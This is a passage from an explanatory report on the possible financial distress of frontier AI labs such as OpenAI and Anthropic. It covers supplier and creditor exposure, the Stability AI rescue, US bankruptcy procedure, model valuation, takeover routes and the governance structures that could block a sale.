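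By this stage, the lab's debt would be distressed, meaning that investors doubt they will be repaid in full and will buy the debt only well below face value. Some funds specialise in buying it. A fund that pays $400 million for a $1 billion claim makes a profit if it recovers $600 million, while a bank that lent the full $1 billion loses $400 million. The fund may therefore accept a deal that the bank would have refused. It may instead have bought the claim to block a deal until it gets a better offer.

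### Why one creditor may refuse

Outside court, a creditor can usually refuse to give up what its contract promises, and sometimes it gains by refusing. Suppose a lab owes four suppliers $5 billion each. If the lab closes, its assets sell for $6 billion and each supplier gets $1.5 billion. If it survives without its debts, it is worth $12 billion, so the suppliers could swap their claims for all of its shares and each hold shares worth $3 billion.

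Now suppose one supplier insists on its full $5 billion. The other three would still do better to give in, because they would split the remaining $7 billion, about $2.3 billion each. But every supplier can make the same calculation. If two hold out for $5 billion each, the other two are left with $1 billion each and would rather let the lab close. A bankruptcy court can sometimes prevent this by binding dissenting creditors to a deal, which is one reason a lab might file for bankruptcy.

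A creditor may also refuse to help a struggling lab because someone else has promised to cover the creditor's losses. OpenAI has agreed to rent a huge planned data centre in Ohio for 20 years from SB Energy, a developer backed by both SoftBank and OpenAI. According to a news report quoted by Zitron, SB Energy would look for another tenant at the same price if OpenAI walked away. If it found none, it would try to sell the site. Nvidia would cover any shortfall in the site's value, up to $105 billion if the first phase is finished.

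Nvidia's guarantee covers only completed buildings and doesn't cover OpenAI's rent. Still, once the buildings are complete, the guarantee would give SB Energy less reason to offer OpenAI cheaper terms. Nvidia would have more reason to want the two to reach a deal, but SB Energy is the landlord.

### What OpenAI's suppliers stand to lose

Most creditors of a failing company lose only what it owes them, but many of OpenAI's suppliers would also lose their investment in it and the sales they expected to make. Future sales can matter more than unpaid bills. Analysts at the bank Mizuho expect Broadcom to sell Anthropic $42 billion of AI products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. That one year of sales would equal the amount Broadcom has agreed to lend through its notes.

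OpenAI has deliberately let its partners do much of the borrowing, a strategy that a senior OpenAI executive described as using "other people's balance sheets". By November 2025 the partners had nearly $100 billion of debt tied to the company, and OpenAI had not drawn on its own credit line, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025).

The table shows some of the largest exposures. Oracle's figure combines its reported total with OpenAI's approximate share, as given in The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. The others come from Zitron, who collected them from company announcements, analysts' notes and press reports. He expects OpenAI to fail, but the figures don't depend on that prediction.

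| Company | What depends on OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Oracle | About half of $638 billion in contracted future sales |
| Microsoft | $250 billion of promised spending on its cloud |
| Nvidia | $30 billion invested in March 2026, and a guarantee of up to $105 billion |
| SoftBank | About $60 billion committed in the 2025 and March 2026 rounds |
| Amazon | $50 billion invested |
| CoreWeave | A five-year contract worth $22.4 billion |
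| Cerebras (AI chips) | A three-year contract worth $20 billion, providing 50% to 70% of its revenue |

These amounts can't be added together, because they measure different things. Amazon has already handed over its $50 billion and could lose all of it. Oracle has yet to provide most of the computing power it has sold to OpenAI, so if OpenAI failed, Oracle would lose the sales but avoid some of the costs. Oracle's risk is the money it has already spent or promised to others. It has $168 billion of debt and $260 billion of data-centre leases that do not appear on its balance sheet, according to 鲍, in *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级*. Only part of this is for OpenAI, but Oracle has to keep paying whether or not OpenAI pays Oracle.

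### How the losses could spread

If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle, Oracle's own lenders would be the next to worry, and some already are. In late 2025 banks lent about $18 billion for a data centre in New Mexico, part of the Stargate programme that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle lead. Banks usually sell most of a loan like this to other investors. In September 2026 the New Mexico lenders were offering theirs at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, a loss of up to $2 billion, and still couldn't sell as much as they had planned, according to 高.

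A loan at 90 cents on the dollar isn't distressed by the usual standards, and the discount reflects Oracle's heavy borrowing as well as fears about OpenAI. But banks that can't sell old loans have less room to make new ones, and other sellers have since appeared, including one that was trying to sell about $500 million of data-centre loans in November. One of those loans was tied to a Stargate site where Oracle had issued a force majeure notice, a warning that events beyond its control may stop it from meeting its obligations (Ehsan, 2026, *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*).

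Share prices also react strongly to news about OpenAI. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $50 billion, not $68 billion. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 5.5%, Broadcom's about 4% and Nvidia's 2.9% (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). The Nasdaq had its worst day since mid-August.

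Yet the gap came mostly from how OpenAI counted its sales, not from lost customers. 杨 reports in *报道：OpenAI年化经常性收入逼近700亿美元，甲骨文股价一度涨超8%* that, about a week earlier, news of annualised revenue near $70 billion had lifted Oracle's shares by as much as 8.2%. If a difference in counting can move Oracle's shares this much, a missed payment would probably move them much more.

### Which suppliers could afford to wait

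The suppliers' dependence gives OpenAI some bargaining power. Zitron expects Microsoft, Google and Amazon to accept late payment, or shares instead of cash, because they would hate to tell their own investors that such a large customer had stopped paying.

How much a supplier should concede depends on what else it could do with its computers. Suppose a lab pays $10 billion a year for a data centre and asks to pay $6 billion. The supplier should refuse if another customer would pay $8 billion, but accept if nobody else would pay more than $3 billion. However, if the supplier owes $7 billion a year in rent and interest on the building, it can't accept $6 billion for long.

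This limits how much suppliers would help in either case. If investors refused to fund one lab, its suppliers could afford to be patient but would have less reason to make concessions. If funding dried up for all labs, suppliers would have more reason to make concessions but would be less able to afford patience.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon are in the best position to wait. Their own large businesses could use some of the spare computers, as S&P pointed out when it downgraded Oracle in July. But even they have less cash to spare than they used to. By the summer of 2026, according to Zitron, Amazon and Google were both spending more cash than they took in.

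Oracle could not wait long for OpenAI to pay. A Wells Fargo analyst expected Oracle to earn about $39 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to May 2028, nearly twice Oracle's operating profit in the year to May 2026. If OpenAI asked to postpone even half of that money, Oracle would probably have to borrow to cover the gap, and one more downgrade would make its debt junk. Some funds would then have to sell its bonds. Oracle might therefore refuse concessions in a rescue because it needed the cash.

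Some of the support would also shrink just when a lab needed it. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo, so weak sales could cost the lab both income and investment.

Suppliers and investors can have more money than outsiders expect. Zitron wrote in the summer that SoftBank could not afford to invest any more in OpenAI, but SoftBank joined the autumn funding round.

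### The rescue of Stability AI

Stability AI, a much smaller company based in London, went through most of these steps in 2023 and 2024. It became famous in 2022 for the image generator Stable Diffusion. That October it raised $101 million at a valuation of about $1 billion, and within a year it was nearly out of cash. Forbes reported in March 2024 that Stability was spending about $99 million a year on computing power and $54 million on wages and other running costs. It expected only $11 million of revenue in 2023.

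Stability first fell behind on its cloud bills. According to Forbes, it paid Amazon $1 million less than it owed for July 2023 and had no plan to pay the $7 million bill for August. By October it also owed Google and CoreWeave a combined $1.6 million. That autumn it raised just under $50 million, mostly from Intel, which was also supplying chips for a supercomputer Stability planned to use.

Stability AI's money did not last. Its founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024 after months of pressure from investors, and two other executives took over temporarily. In April the company cut about 10% of its staff. The Information reported that the company had lost more than $30 million in the first quarter on revenue of less than $5 million, and that it owed close to $100 million to cloud companies and others.

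In June a group of investors including Sean Parker, the first president of Facebook, put about $80 million into Stability. Prem Akkaraju, who had run the visual-effects company Weta Digital, became chief executive. Suppliers forgave about $100 million of debt in the deal and released Stability from about $300 million of future commitments, according to The Information. The suppliers gave up more than the new investors put in, and Stability never went through bankruptcy.

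The case shows that cloud companies will write off a lab's debts when new owners bring fresh money. But they could easily afford to write off Stability's. Amazon's sales in 2023 were about $575 billion, or $100 million every hour and a half. Oracle would find it harder to forgive OpenAI's debts, because OpenAI accounts for about half of its contracted future sales. New investors are also much easier to find for $80 million than for the tens of billions of dollars OpenAI would need each year.

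Stability also survived as a different kind of company. Several researchers behind Stable Diffusion left and started a competitor, Black Forest Labs, in 2024. Under new management, Stability concentrated on tools for film, music and advertising, which cost far less to develop than a frontier model.

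## How would a bankruptcy court handle a frontier lab?

If a frontier lab went bankrupt in the United States, the court would probably approve a sale of the whole business within a few months. The law also allows a company to reorganise and stay independent, but that usually takes more than a year, and a lab that burns billions of dollars a month would struggle to borrow enough to last that long.

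### Filing and the halt on debt collection

A Chapter 11 case begins when a company files a petition with a bankruptcy court, or when its creditors file one against it. According to *Chapter 11*, the U.S. Courts guide to the procedure, the company has to list its assets, debts and unfinished contracts, and its managers normally stay in charge. Judges rarely replace them with a trustee, and need a reason such as fraud or gross mismanagement to do so.

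A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which bars creditors from collecting old debts. A cloud company couldn't sue the lab for unpaid bills, and a secured creditor couldn't seize the lab's chips without the judge's permission. The lab generally stops paying old bills, but it has to pay for whatever it uses after the filing. A lab that owed $5 billion for past computing could postpone that debt, but would need cash for next month's computing.

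A supplier usually can't cancel a contract just because its customer has filed for bankruptcy, even if the contract says it can. Credit lines are an exception, since banks don't have to keep lending to a bankrupt company. OpenAI would lose access to the undrawn part of its $4 billion credit line.

A committee represents the unsecured creditors and ordinarily consists of those with the seven largest claims. At OpenAI, most members would probably be cloud and chip suppliers. Some of these suppliers also own shares in OpenAI, and one or two might want to buy the company, which would put them at odds with creditors who only want the highest price.

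The lab may also be able to recover payments it made in the 90 days before filing, or in the year before filing if they went to insiders such as directors. Suppliers have defences, especially for bills the lab paid on its normal terms. But if a struggling lab paid off one supplier's overdue bills and left other suppliers unpaid, the favoured supplier might have to return the money.

### The bankruptcy loan

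The lab needs cash to keep operating during the case. OpenAI forecasts that it will burn $40 billion in 2027, and at that rate six months would cost $20 billion. If revenue stayed at September's level and costs didn't fall, six months would cost more than $47 billion. OpenAI could reduce these figures by halting training runs and dropping contracts, though it would lose some customers.

A lab that files for bankruptcy early enough can pay for the case with its own cash. If a lender has a claim on that cash, the lab needs the lender's consent or the judge's permission to spend it. This would probably not affect OpenAI, which had no borrowings in March. But boards have reasons to delay filing, because shareholders often lose everything in bankruptcy and a new investor might still appear. A lab that waits until its cash is nearly gone needs a bankruptcy loan, known as debtor-in-possession financing.

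To attract a lender to a bankrupt company, the judge can put the new loan ahead of unsecured debts or give the lender a claim on the company's assets. *Loans to Chapter 11 Firms* (Eckbo, Li and Wang, 2023) studied 545 of these loans from 2002 to 2019 and found that the lenders faced almost no risk. They demanded far more security than they needed and attached strict conditions. Borrowers still paid an average of 6.58 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, nearly double what very risky companies paid outside bankruptcy. At that average margin, if the benchmark were 4%, borrowing $20 billion for six months would cost about $1.1 billion in interest.

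General Motors is the clearest precedent for a loan of this size. In June 2009 a judge allowed the carmaker to borrow $33.3 billion from the US and Canadian governments (Caulfield, 2009, *GM Gets OK To Tap $33.3B In DIP Financing*). It could use $15 billion of that in the first three weeks (Fox News, 2015). No private lender had been willing to provide the money.

Private bankruptcy loans have been much smaller. The power company Energy Future Holdings borrowed $9.9 billion through two loans in 2014. Davis Polk's *Key Developments and Trends in DIP Financing* calls this a "massive outlier". The chemicals company Lyondell arranged $8 billion in 2009, but the magazine *CFO* reports that $3.25 billion of it was a roll-up, old debt that lenders moved into the new, better-protected loan. The car-parts maker First Brands got only $1.1 billion of new money in 2025, according to its lawyers at Weil,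 who describe the case as that year's largest corporate restructuring.

These records don't set a firm limit, because lenders care mostly about what they can recover. If a buyer had already agreed to pay $100 billion for the lab, a $20 billion loan with first claim on the proceeds would be fairly safe, and a group of banks and funds might provide it. Without a buyer, lenders would have to rely on assets that are hard to value.

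Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues warn in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* that AI companies may struggle to finance a Chapter 11 case when they don't fully own what they want to pledge as collateral. But their paper covers companies that build on somebody else's model and deliberately excludes those that develop and run their own. A frontier lab has a better claim to its main asset, the model, so its lenders would worry more about how long the model would stay valuable than about who owns it.

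The most likely lenders are a government or a technology company that wants to buy the lab. Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI shows that one company can commit enough money. A lender that wants to buy also has an advantage in the sale because it can usually make a credit bid, which means offering to cancel its loan as part of the price. A lender owed $20 billion could bid $30 billion with $10 billion in cash, while every other bidder would need the full $30 billion.

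### Keeping or rejecting contracts

In Chapter 11, a company can choose which of its unfinished contracts to keep. To keep one, it has to make up missed payments and show that it can meet the remaining terms. It can't keep the cheap years of a contract and drop the expensive ones. Rejecting a contract counts as a breach, as Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* explains. The supplier can claim damages, but the claim is unsecured and may be paid at only a fraction of its face value.

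Suppose a lab has ten years left on a contract for computing power at $10 billion a year, and rejects it. Each year, the supplier saves $3 billion in running costs and earns $4 billion by renting the computers to someone else. That leaves it $3 billion a year worse off, so it claims $30 billion. (A court would reduce this somewhat, because the supplier would have had to wait years for most of the money.) If unsecured creditors receive 25 cents on the dollar, the supplier gets $7.5 billion.

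If nobody else wants the computers, the same supplier loses $7 billion a year and claims $70 billion. OpenAI's $665 billion of purchase commitments could therefore produce much larger claims if funding dried up across the industry than if investors had turned down OpenAI alone. In either case, the threat of rejecting its contracts would help the lab negotiate. A supplier that expects to recover 25 cents on the dollar for its losses may prefer to cut its price and keep the customer.

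The lab may have less choice over licences, such as those that let it use a publisher's articles. Under federal law, a company generally can't transfer a non-exclusive copyright or patent licence without the owner's consent. In some federal circuits, it also needs that consent to keep the licence through a bankruptcy. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) lists these circuits, which include those covering Delaware and California. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies based in San Francisco, so they would normally file in one of those states. A publisher could then ask for more money for its consent.

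### Could the cap on landlords' claims apply?

Landlords get less than other suppliers when a bankrupt company abandons a long contract. Section 502(b)(6) of the Bankruptcy Code caps a landlord's damages at the greater of one year's rent or the rent for 15% of the remaining term, up to a maximum of three years' rent. The landlord can also claim unpaid rent from before the filing.

If the ten-year computing contract above counted as a lease of property, the supplier could claim payment for only 15% of the term, or a year and a half. That would be $15 billion instead of $30 billion or $70 billion.

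The cap covers only leases of "real property", meaning land and buildings. OpenAI's 20-year deal with SB Energy for the Ohio data centre seems the most likely to qualify, and SB Energy could then claim at most three years' rent in damages.

A contract with Oracle or Microsoft for computing power looks more like a service. The supplier owns the chips, pays for the electricity, keeps everything running and may be free to move the work to another building. The customer never takes possession of a particular space. A contract to rent chips is an equipment lease, so the cap wouldn't cover that either.

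Many deals combine a building, power and machines. Courts tend to look at what a contract does rather than its title, so a judge might treat the whole deal as a service or apply the cap only to the part that pays for the building. The other unsecured creditors would argue for the cap, since a smaller claim for the landlord leaves more for them. With tens of billions of dollars at stake and little precedent, the landlord and the other creditors would probably litigate for a long time.

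### A reorganisation plan

The traditional way out of Chapter 11 is a plan that sets out what each group of creditors will receive. For the first 120 days only the company can propose one, and the judge can extend that period up to 18 months. Creditors then vote in classes. A class accepts the plan if the creditors in favour make up more than half of the class by number and are owed at least two-thirds of the money owed to it.

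This can solve the holdout problem that makes rescues outside court difficult. If three of the four suppliers in the earlier example agree to swap their debts for shares, their 75% of the claims is enough to bind the fourth, but if two refuse, the vote fails.

The judge must also find that the company is unlikely to need liquidation or another reorganisation soon afterwards, which would be harder for a lab to show. Dropping contracts would reduce OpenAI's costs, but it would also take away computers that the company uses to earn revenue and train models. Unless OpenAI could break even with what was left, it would need an investor to promise more money, and it would have ended up in court because it couldn't find one.

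Time is the other obstacle. Large companies take 16 months on average to restructure and leave Chapter 11, according to *Rent Extraction by Super-Priority Lenders* (Eckbo, Li and Wang, 2019). At $40 billion a year, 16 months would cost a lab about $53 billion.

A prepackaged bankruptcy can be much faster than an ordinary one, because the company agrees on a plan with its main creditors before it files. Nygaard writes in *The Rescue of the US Auto Industry, Module B* that General Motors had too many creditors for this to work. OpenAI might have a better chance, since most of its commitments are to a few suppliers. Those suppliers would still need to fund the company afterwards or find somebody else to do it.

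### A section 363 sale

A section 363 sale lets a bankrupt company sell its business without waiting for a plan. The company usually finds a first bidder, gives others a few weeks to offer more, and asks the judge to approve the best offer. The buyer chooses which assets and contracts to take, usually free of the old debts. Creditors can object to the sale, but they don't vote on it. They receive the proceeds later, often under a plan that only divides up the money.

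General Motors sold its main business in bankruptcy in 2009 without first getting a full plan approved. Some bondholders objected that a company could sell nearly everything it owned only through such a plan. Judge Robert Gerber of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York rejected that argument in his *Decision on Debtors’ Motion for Approval of (1) Sale of Assets*. He applied an established test, which requires a "good business reason" for selling before a plan, and found that the only alternative was liquidation. The US Treasury's loan would have ended if he hadn't approved the sale by 10 July. The buyer, a new company sponsored by the Treasury, paid largely by cancelling government loans, and the sale closed 40 days after GM filed for bankruptcy.

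Companies that bought cars in bulk were already reducing their orders in June because they weren't sure what would happen to General Motors. A lab would be at least as exposed, since many of its business customers can easily switch to a rival's model. Key researchers could leave just as quickly, and the lab's model would be ageing. These pressures would give the lab a strong case under Gerber's test, and a lender would probably insist on a deadline, as the Treasury did.

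A fast sale can also lower the price. A bidder needs time to inspect the business and raise money, so a short deadline favours companies that already know the lab well, including its suppliers and its bankruptcy lender. Nobody made a competing offer for General Motors. If only one company bid for a lab, unsecured creditors would have to accept its offer or persuade the judge to allow more time, at a cost of more than $3 billion a month.

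### Liquidation under Chapter 7

In Chapter 7, a trustee replaces the managers, normally closes the business and sells its assets. A company can file for Chapter 7 directly or convert its case from Chapter 11. Creditors can also ask the court to convert the case if the company keeps losing money and has no reasonable prospect of recovery. A lab that is burning a lot of cash and has no new investor could easily fit that description, although the judge can refuse if liquidation would leave creditors worse off.

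Liquidation under Chapter 7 would usually leave a lab's creditors worse off than selling it as a running business. General Motors had about $82 billion of assets on its books, but its consultants estimated that liquidation would raise only $6 billion to $10 billion and leave unsecured creditors with nothing. A trustee could still sell the lab's model weights, its brand and the chips it owned. But if the service had already shut down, the buyer would have to win back customers and hire new staff while the model went out of date. Chapter 7 is therefore most likely if nobody will lend the lab enough to stay open until a sale.

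### Who would get paid

Sale proceeds go to creditors in a fixed order. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab sells its business for $100 billion. It has a bankruptcy loan of $20 billion, secured debt of $30 billion and unsecured claims of $200 billion, mostly from rejected compute contracts.

| Order of payment | Owed | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy loan | $20 billion | $20 billion |
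| Secured creditors | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Unsecured creditors | $200 billion | $50 billion |
| Shareholders | Whatever is left | Nothing |

The unsecured creditors share $50 billion, or 25 cents for each dollar they are owed. The example leaves out legal fees and some wages and taxes, which are paid before ordinary unsecured claims. It also assumes that the collateral is worth enough to cover the secured loans.

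Almost all the risk falls on the unsecured creditors. If the sale brought in only $60 billion, the first two groups would still get all their money, but unsecured creditors would get 5 cents on the dollar. At a burn rate of $40 billion a year, each extra month in court would add $3.3 billion to the bankruptcy loan and cost unsecured creditors another 1.7 cents on the dollar. Shareholders would receive something only if the business sold for more than $250 billion.

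The cap on landlords' claims could change how the $50 billion is divided. If $80 billion of the unsecured claims came from data-centre leases and the cap cut them to $40 billion, total unsecured claims would fall to $160 billion, and each unsecured creditor would get about 31 cents per dollar of allowed claims. The landlords would receive $12.5 billion instead of $20 billion, and the other unsecured creditors would share the $7.5 billion difference.

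### What is an ageing model worth?

An auction shows what bidders will pay, but the court may still need an independent estimate of the lab's value, for example to decide whether the only bid is fair. Insolvency specialists most often use discounted cash flow, according to a survey cited in *A Primer on Generative AI and Valuation Considerations for Insolvency Professionals* (Sandy, Klotz and Moore, 2025). This method adds up the cash a business is expected to earn, counting later years for less because that money takes longer to arrive and may never come.

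The result depends heavily on how quickly customers leave for newer models. Suppose a model will earn $6 billion next year, after running costs, and its earnings will halve each year after that. If buyers want a 20% annual return, the model is worth about $8.6 billion today. If its earnings fall by only 20% a year, it is worth $15 billion. In the first case, if the sale takes a year, the model's value falls by half, to $4.3 billion.

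Specialists also value a company by comparing it with similar ones. Sandy and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that too few AI developers published detailed accounts for this to work well, but that this might change as some went public. They recommended comparing revenue instead of profit for companies with no earnings. Anthropic has since listed, and in early December its market value of $1.4 trillion was about 21 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. At that multiple, OpenAI would be worth roughly $1 trillion on revenue of $50 billion. A bankrupt lab would be worth far less, though, because its customers and staff would be leaving and it would still be losing money.

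Past sales of similar companies would help more, but no frontier lab has yet gone through a distressed sale. A buyer could also estimate the cost of training an equally good model itself. That cost is a rough ceiling on the price of the weights alone, though a buyer in a hurry might pay more to save time.

Another option is to value the lab as venture capitalists might, by weighing several possible outcomes. If a buyer sees a 30% chance that the lab will be worth $300 billion and a 70% chance that it will be worth $20 billion, the average is $104 billion. Lowering the chance of the higher value to 20% cuts the average to $76 billion. In the example above, that difference would cost unsecured creditors 14 cents on the dollar, so they would have good reason to hire their own experts and argue about the odds.

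### What AI bankruptcies have settled so far

Courts have decided very little about AI companies' assets. The best-known case is Builder.ai, a start-up that sold AI-assisted app development. Its parent company filed for Chapter 7 in Delaware in June 2025, after questions about whether human programmers were doing work that the company attributed to AI. The case mostly concerned alleged fraud, so the court had little occasion to rule on model weights, training data or computing contracts. In June 2026 the law firm Morgan Lewis could find virtually no bankruptcies that showed how courts would treat such assets.

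The genetic-testing company 23andMe, which filed for Chapter 11 in 2025, offers more guidance on personal data. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission intervened when it tried to sell the genetic data of millions of customers. The court approved a sale to a non-profit linked to the company's founder after an independent ombudsman examined the privacy questions. According to Baker Donelson, the court also held that state privacy laws still applied, and that the relevant privacy policy was the formal one in force on the day of filing. A company that bought OpenAI and wanted to train its own models on old ChatGPT conversations would probably face the same restrictions.

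## Could a cloud company or another rival buy it?

A large technology company could buy a failing frontier lab if the price fell far enough, or if the lab's owners accepted shares instead of cash. Getting approval would probably be harder than finding the money. The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic can reject a buyer, and competition authorities would have strong grounds to oppose a sale to Google or another frontier lab.

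### Four ways to take over a lab

In a full merger, the buyer pays the lab's shareholders and gets the whole company, including its debts. The buyer usually keeps the lab as a subsidiary, so creditors have a claim on the lab but not on the buyer. The buyer still has to pay them if it wants the lab to keep its computers. Mergers tend to be slow, because the lab's board, its shareholders and competition authorities all have to agree. Microsoft announced its $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard in January 2022 and completed it 21 months later.

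A buyer can purchase only selected assets, such as the model weights, the brand and the customer contracts. It pays the lab, not the shareholders, and generally does not take on the lab's debts. The deal can close within weeks if no authority objects. But if an insolvent lab sells its assets too cheaply, creditors can ask a court to reverse the sale. A court-supervised sale removes most of that risk.

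An existing investor can also raise its stake until it has control. The lab's debts don't change, and the lab gets money only if the investor buys new shares instead of other people's. If an investor owns 25% of a lab worth $100 billion and puts in $50 billion for new shares, it then owns $75 billion of a company worth $150 billion, or half. The cash could arrive within weeks, unless the change of control needs official approval first. At that valuation, control would cost slightly more than the $45 billion OpenAI expects to burn this year.

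In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays a start-up for a licence to its technology and offers jobs to its founders and best researchers. The start-up keeps its debts and often passes much of the payment to its investors. These deals can take effect within days because the buyer doesn't acquire the company and usually doesn't wait for approval from competition authorities.

### What happened to earlier targets

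Big technology companies have mostly absorbed AI developers by licensing their technology and hiring their staff. SpaceX's merger with xAI is the main exception. Most of the prices below come from press reports.

| Company | Buyer and date | Price | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | About $650 million | A small company selling AI to businesses |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | About $330 million | A small team working on AI agents |
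| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | The chatbot app and most of the staff |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The product and most of the staff, which another start-up bought |
| xAI | SpaceX, February 2026 | $250 billion in shares | The whole business, inside SpaceX |

Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 to train its own models. Nine months later, its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its roughly 70 employees moved to Microsoft. Microsoft paid Inflection about $620 million to license its models and a further sum for its promise not to sue over the hiring. Investors reportedly got back slightly more than they had put in.

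The cost of training models played a part in Adept's deal too. The company said its original plan would have required it to devote much of its attention to raising money. Character.AI also moved away from building its own large models and relied more on other developers' models. All three companies survived, but none kept competing to build the most capable models.

Windsurf, which made a coding tool, shows how quickly a company's buyer can change. OpenAI had agreed to buy it for $3 billion, but the agreement lapsed, reportedly in part because of a dispute over Microsoft's access to Windsurf's technology. Google then hired the chief executive and about 40 others. Three days later the start-up Cognition bought the rest of the company for a reported $250 million.

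A much bigger deal of this kind is possible. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay a reported $20 billion to license the technology of Groq, a rival chip designer, and hire its leaders. Microsoft came close to absorbing OpenAI in a similar way in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models, so it would have needed only the people. It offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him, but the board reinstated him within days.

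Moving OpenAI's best researchers to Microsoft would be harder today because OpenAI has about $665 billion of purchase commitments. The remaining company would still have those contracts but would find it harder to earn the money to pay for them. Suppliers could argue in court that OpenAI had given away its most valuable assets for too little. Inflection and Adept had far fewer creditors.

The xAI merger is the only completed takeover of a frontier lab, but it is a poor guide to price because Elon Musk controlled both companies and xAI's investors received SpaceX shares instead of cash. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and gave xAI's owners a fifth of the combined company. An independent buyer might have offered much less for a lab that was reportedly burning about $1 billion a month.

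### Which rivals already own part of the labs?

After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of it, a stake then worth about $135 billion, according to 金融界's *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026). OpenAI has since sold new shares, including about 14% of the company in the March 2026 round, so Microsoft's share would have fallen to roughly 23% unless it bought some of them.

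Microsoft also has a commercial reason to keep OpenAI alive. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the third quarter, which was about 11% of Microsoft's total and as much as OpenAI's own revenue for the quarter. If Microsoft bought OpenAI, it could no longer count sales to OpenAI as revenue, although it would gain OpenAI's sales to outside customers.

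In the restructuring, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, but that right never covered a sale of the company. In their joint announcement, the two companies mentioned no Microsoft veto over a takeover, though their full agreement is private. Microsoft also has less reason to buy the whole company because it has a licence to OpenAI's models.

According to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic at its listing and Google owned 13.4%. Together they have invested about $51 billion, and their shares were worth about $308 billion at the offer price. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if converted into shares, but they can convert only while it owns no more than 12% of Anthropic. Amazon could have waived that limit for the listing but chose not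 to.

These shares don't give Amazon or Google a vote on ordinary matters. Anthropic says in its filing that they generally become voting shares if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A third company could therefore gain votes by buying Amazon's shares, but it couldn't take control this way.

### Who could refuse a sale?

Anthropic's seven founders could outvote an investor that bought every share of the company on the market. Together they hold a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

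After that, Anthropic's board would divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Staggered terms stop a hostile buyer from replacing the whole board at one annual meeting.

A buyer would also have to deal with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission. The Trust's power comes mainly from choosing four of the seven directors. A merger under Delaware law needs approval from both the board and the shareholders, so those four directors could stop a sale even if the founders wanted it. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the Trust can halt company decisions, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily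 management.

The Trust should at least hear about a takeover in time to act. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that before the listing, Anthropic had to give the Trust advance notice of any transfer of most of the company's shares or of a sufficiently capable model. A licence-and-hire deal could count as the second kind of transfer. The post predicted that Anthropic would amend its charter again when it listed, so the details may have changed.

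Several other provisions limit the Trust:

- One of its four board seats was vacant in October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the charter at the time the chief executive could break a tie.
- For one of the four seats, a board committee can reject the Trust's choice and let employees vote on it, 许 reports. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.
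- Shareholders could change the Trust's powers by a large enough majority under its original design, and the required majority was to grow over time, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

OpenAI is similarly protected by the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls it. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the Foundation owned 26% of the company after the restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft, but that only the Foundation appoints the board. It could therefore replace directors who supported a sale it disliked. Fortune (2026) reports that the Foundation's safety committee can also veto safety-related decisions. These might include giving the model weights to a buyer with weak security.

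The same article quotes a critic who doubts that the Foundation is much of a constraint, because nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation is therefore unlikely to block a sale the company wants. The overlap matters less when both want to refuse an offer, as in February 2025, when the board unanimously turned down a bid of $97.4 billion from a group led by Musk for the non-profit's controlling interest in OpenAI.

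OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company usually have to seek the best price once they decide to sell it for cash. Directors at OpenAI or Anthropic would be freer to accept a lower offer from a buyer they trusted more.

These protections are strongest while the lab still has cash. If the board refuses every buyer and no new investor appears, the lab goes bankrupt. A judge can then approve a sale of its assets without a shareholder vote. Directors chosen by the Trust or the Foundation could still recommend a bid, but creditors would argue for the highest one.

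### Who could afford a frontier lab?

None of the big technology companies could pay $1.25 trillion in cash for OpenAI. The table shows what four of them reported having at the end of 2025.

| Company | Cash and marketable securities | Annual free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $127 billion | $73 billion |
| Amazon | $123 billion | $11 billion |
| Microsoft | $89 billion | $72 billion (year to June 2025) |
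| Meta | $82 billion | $44 billion |

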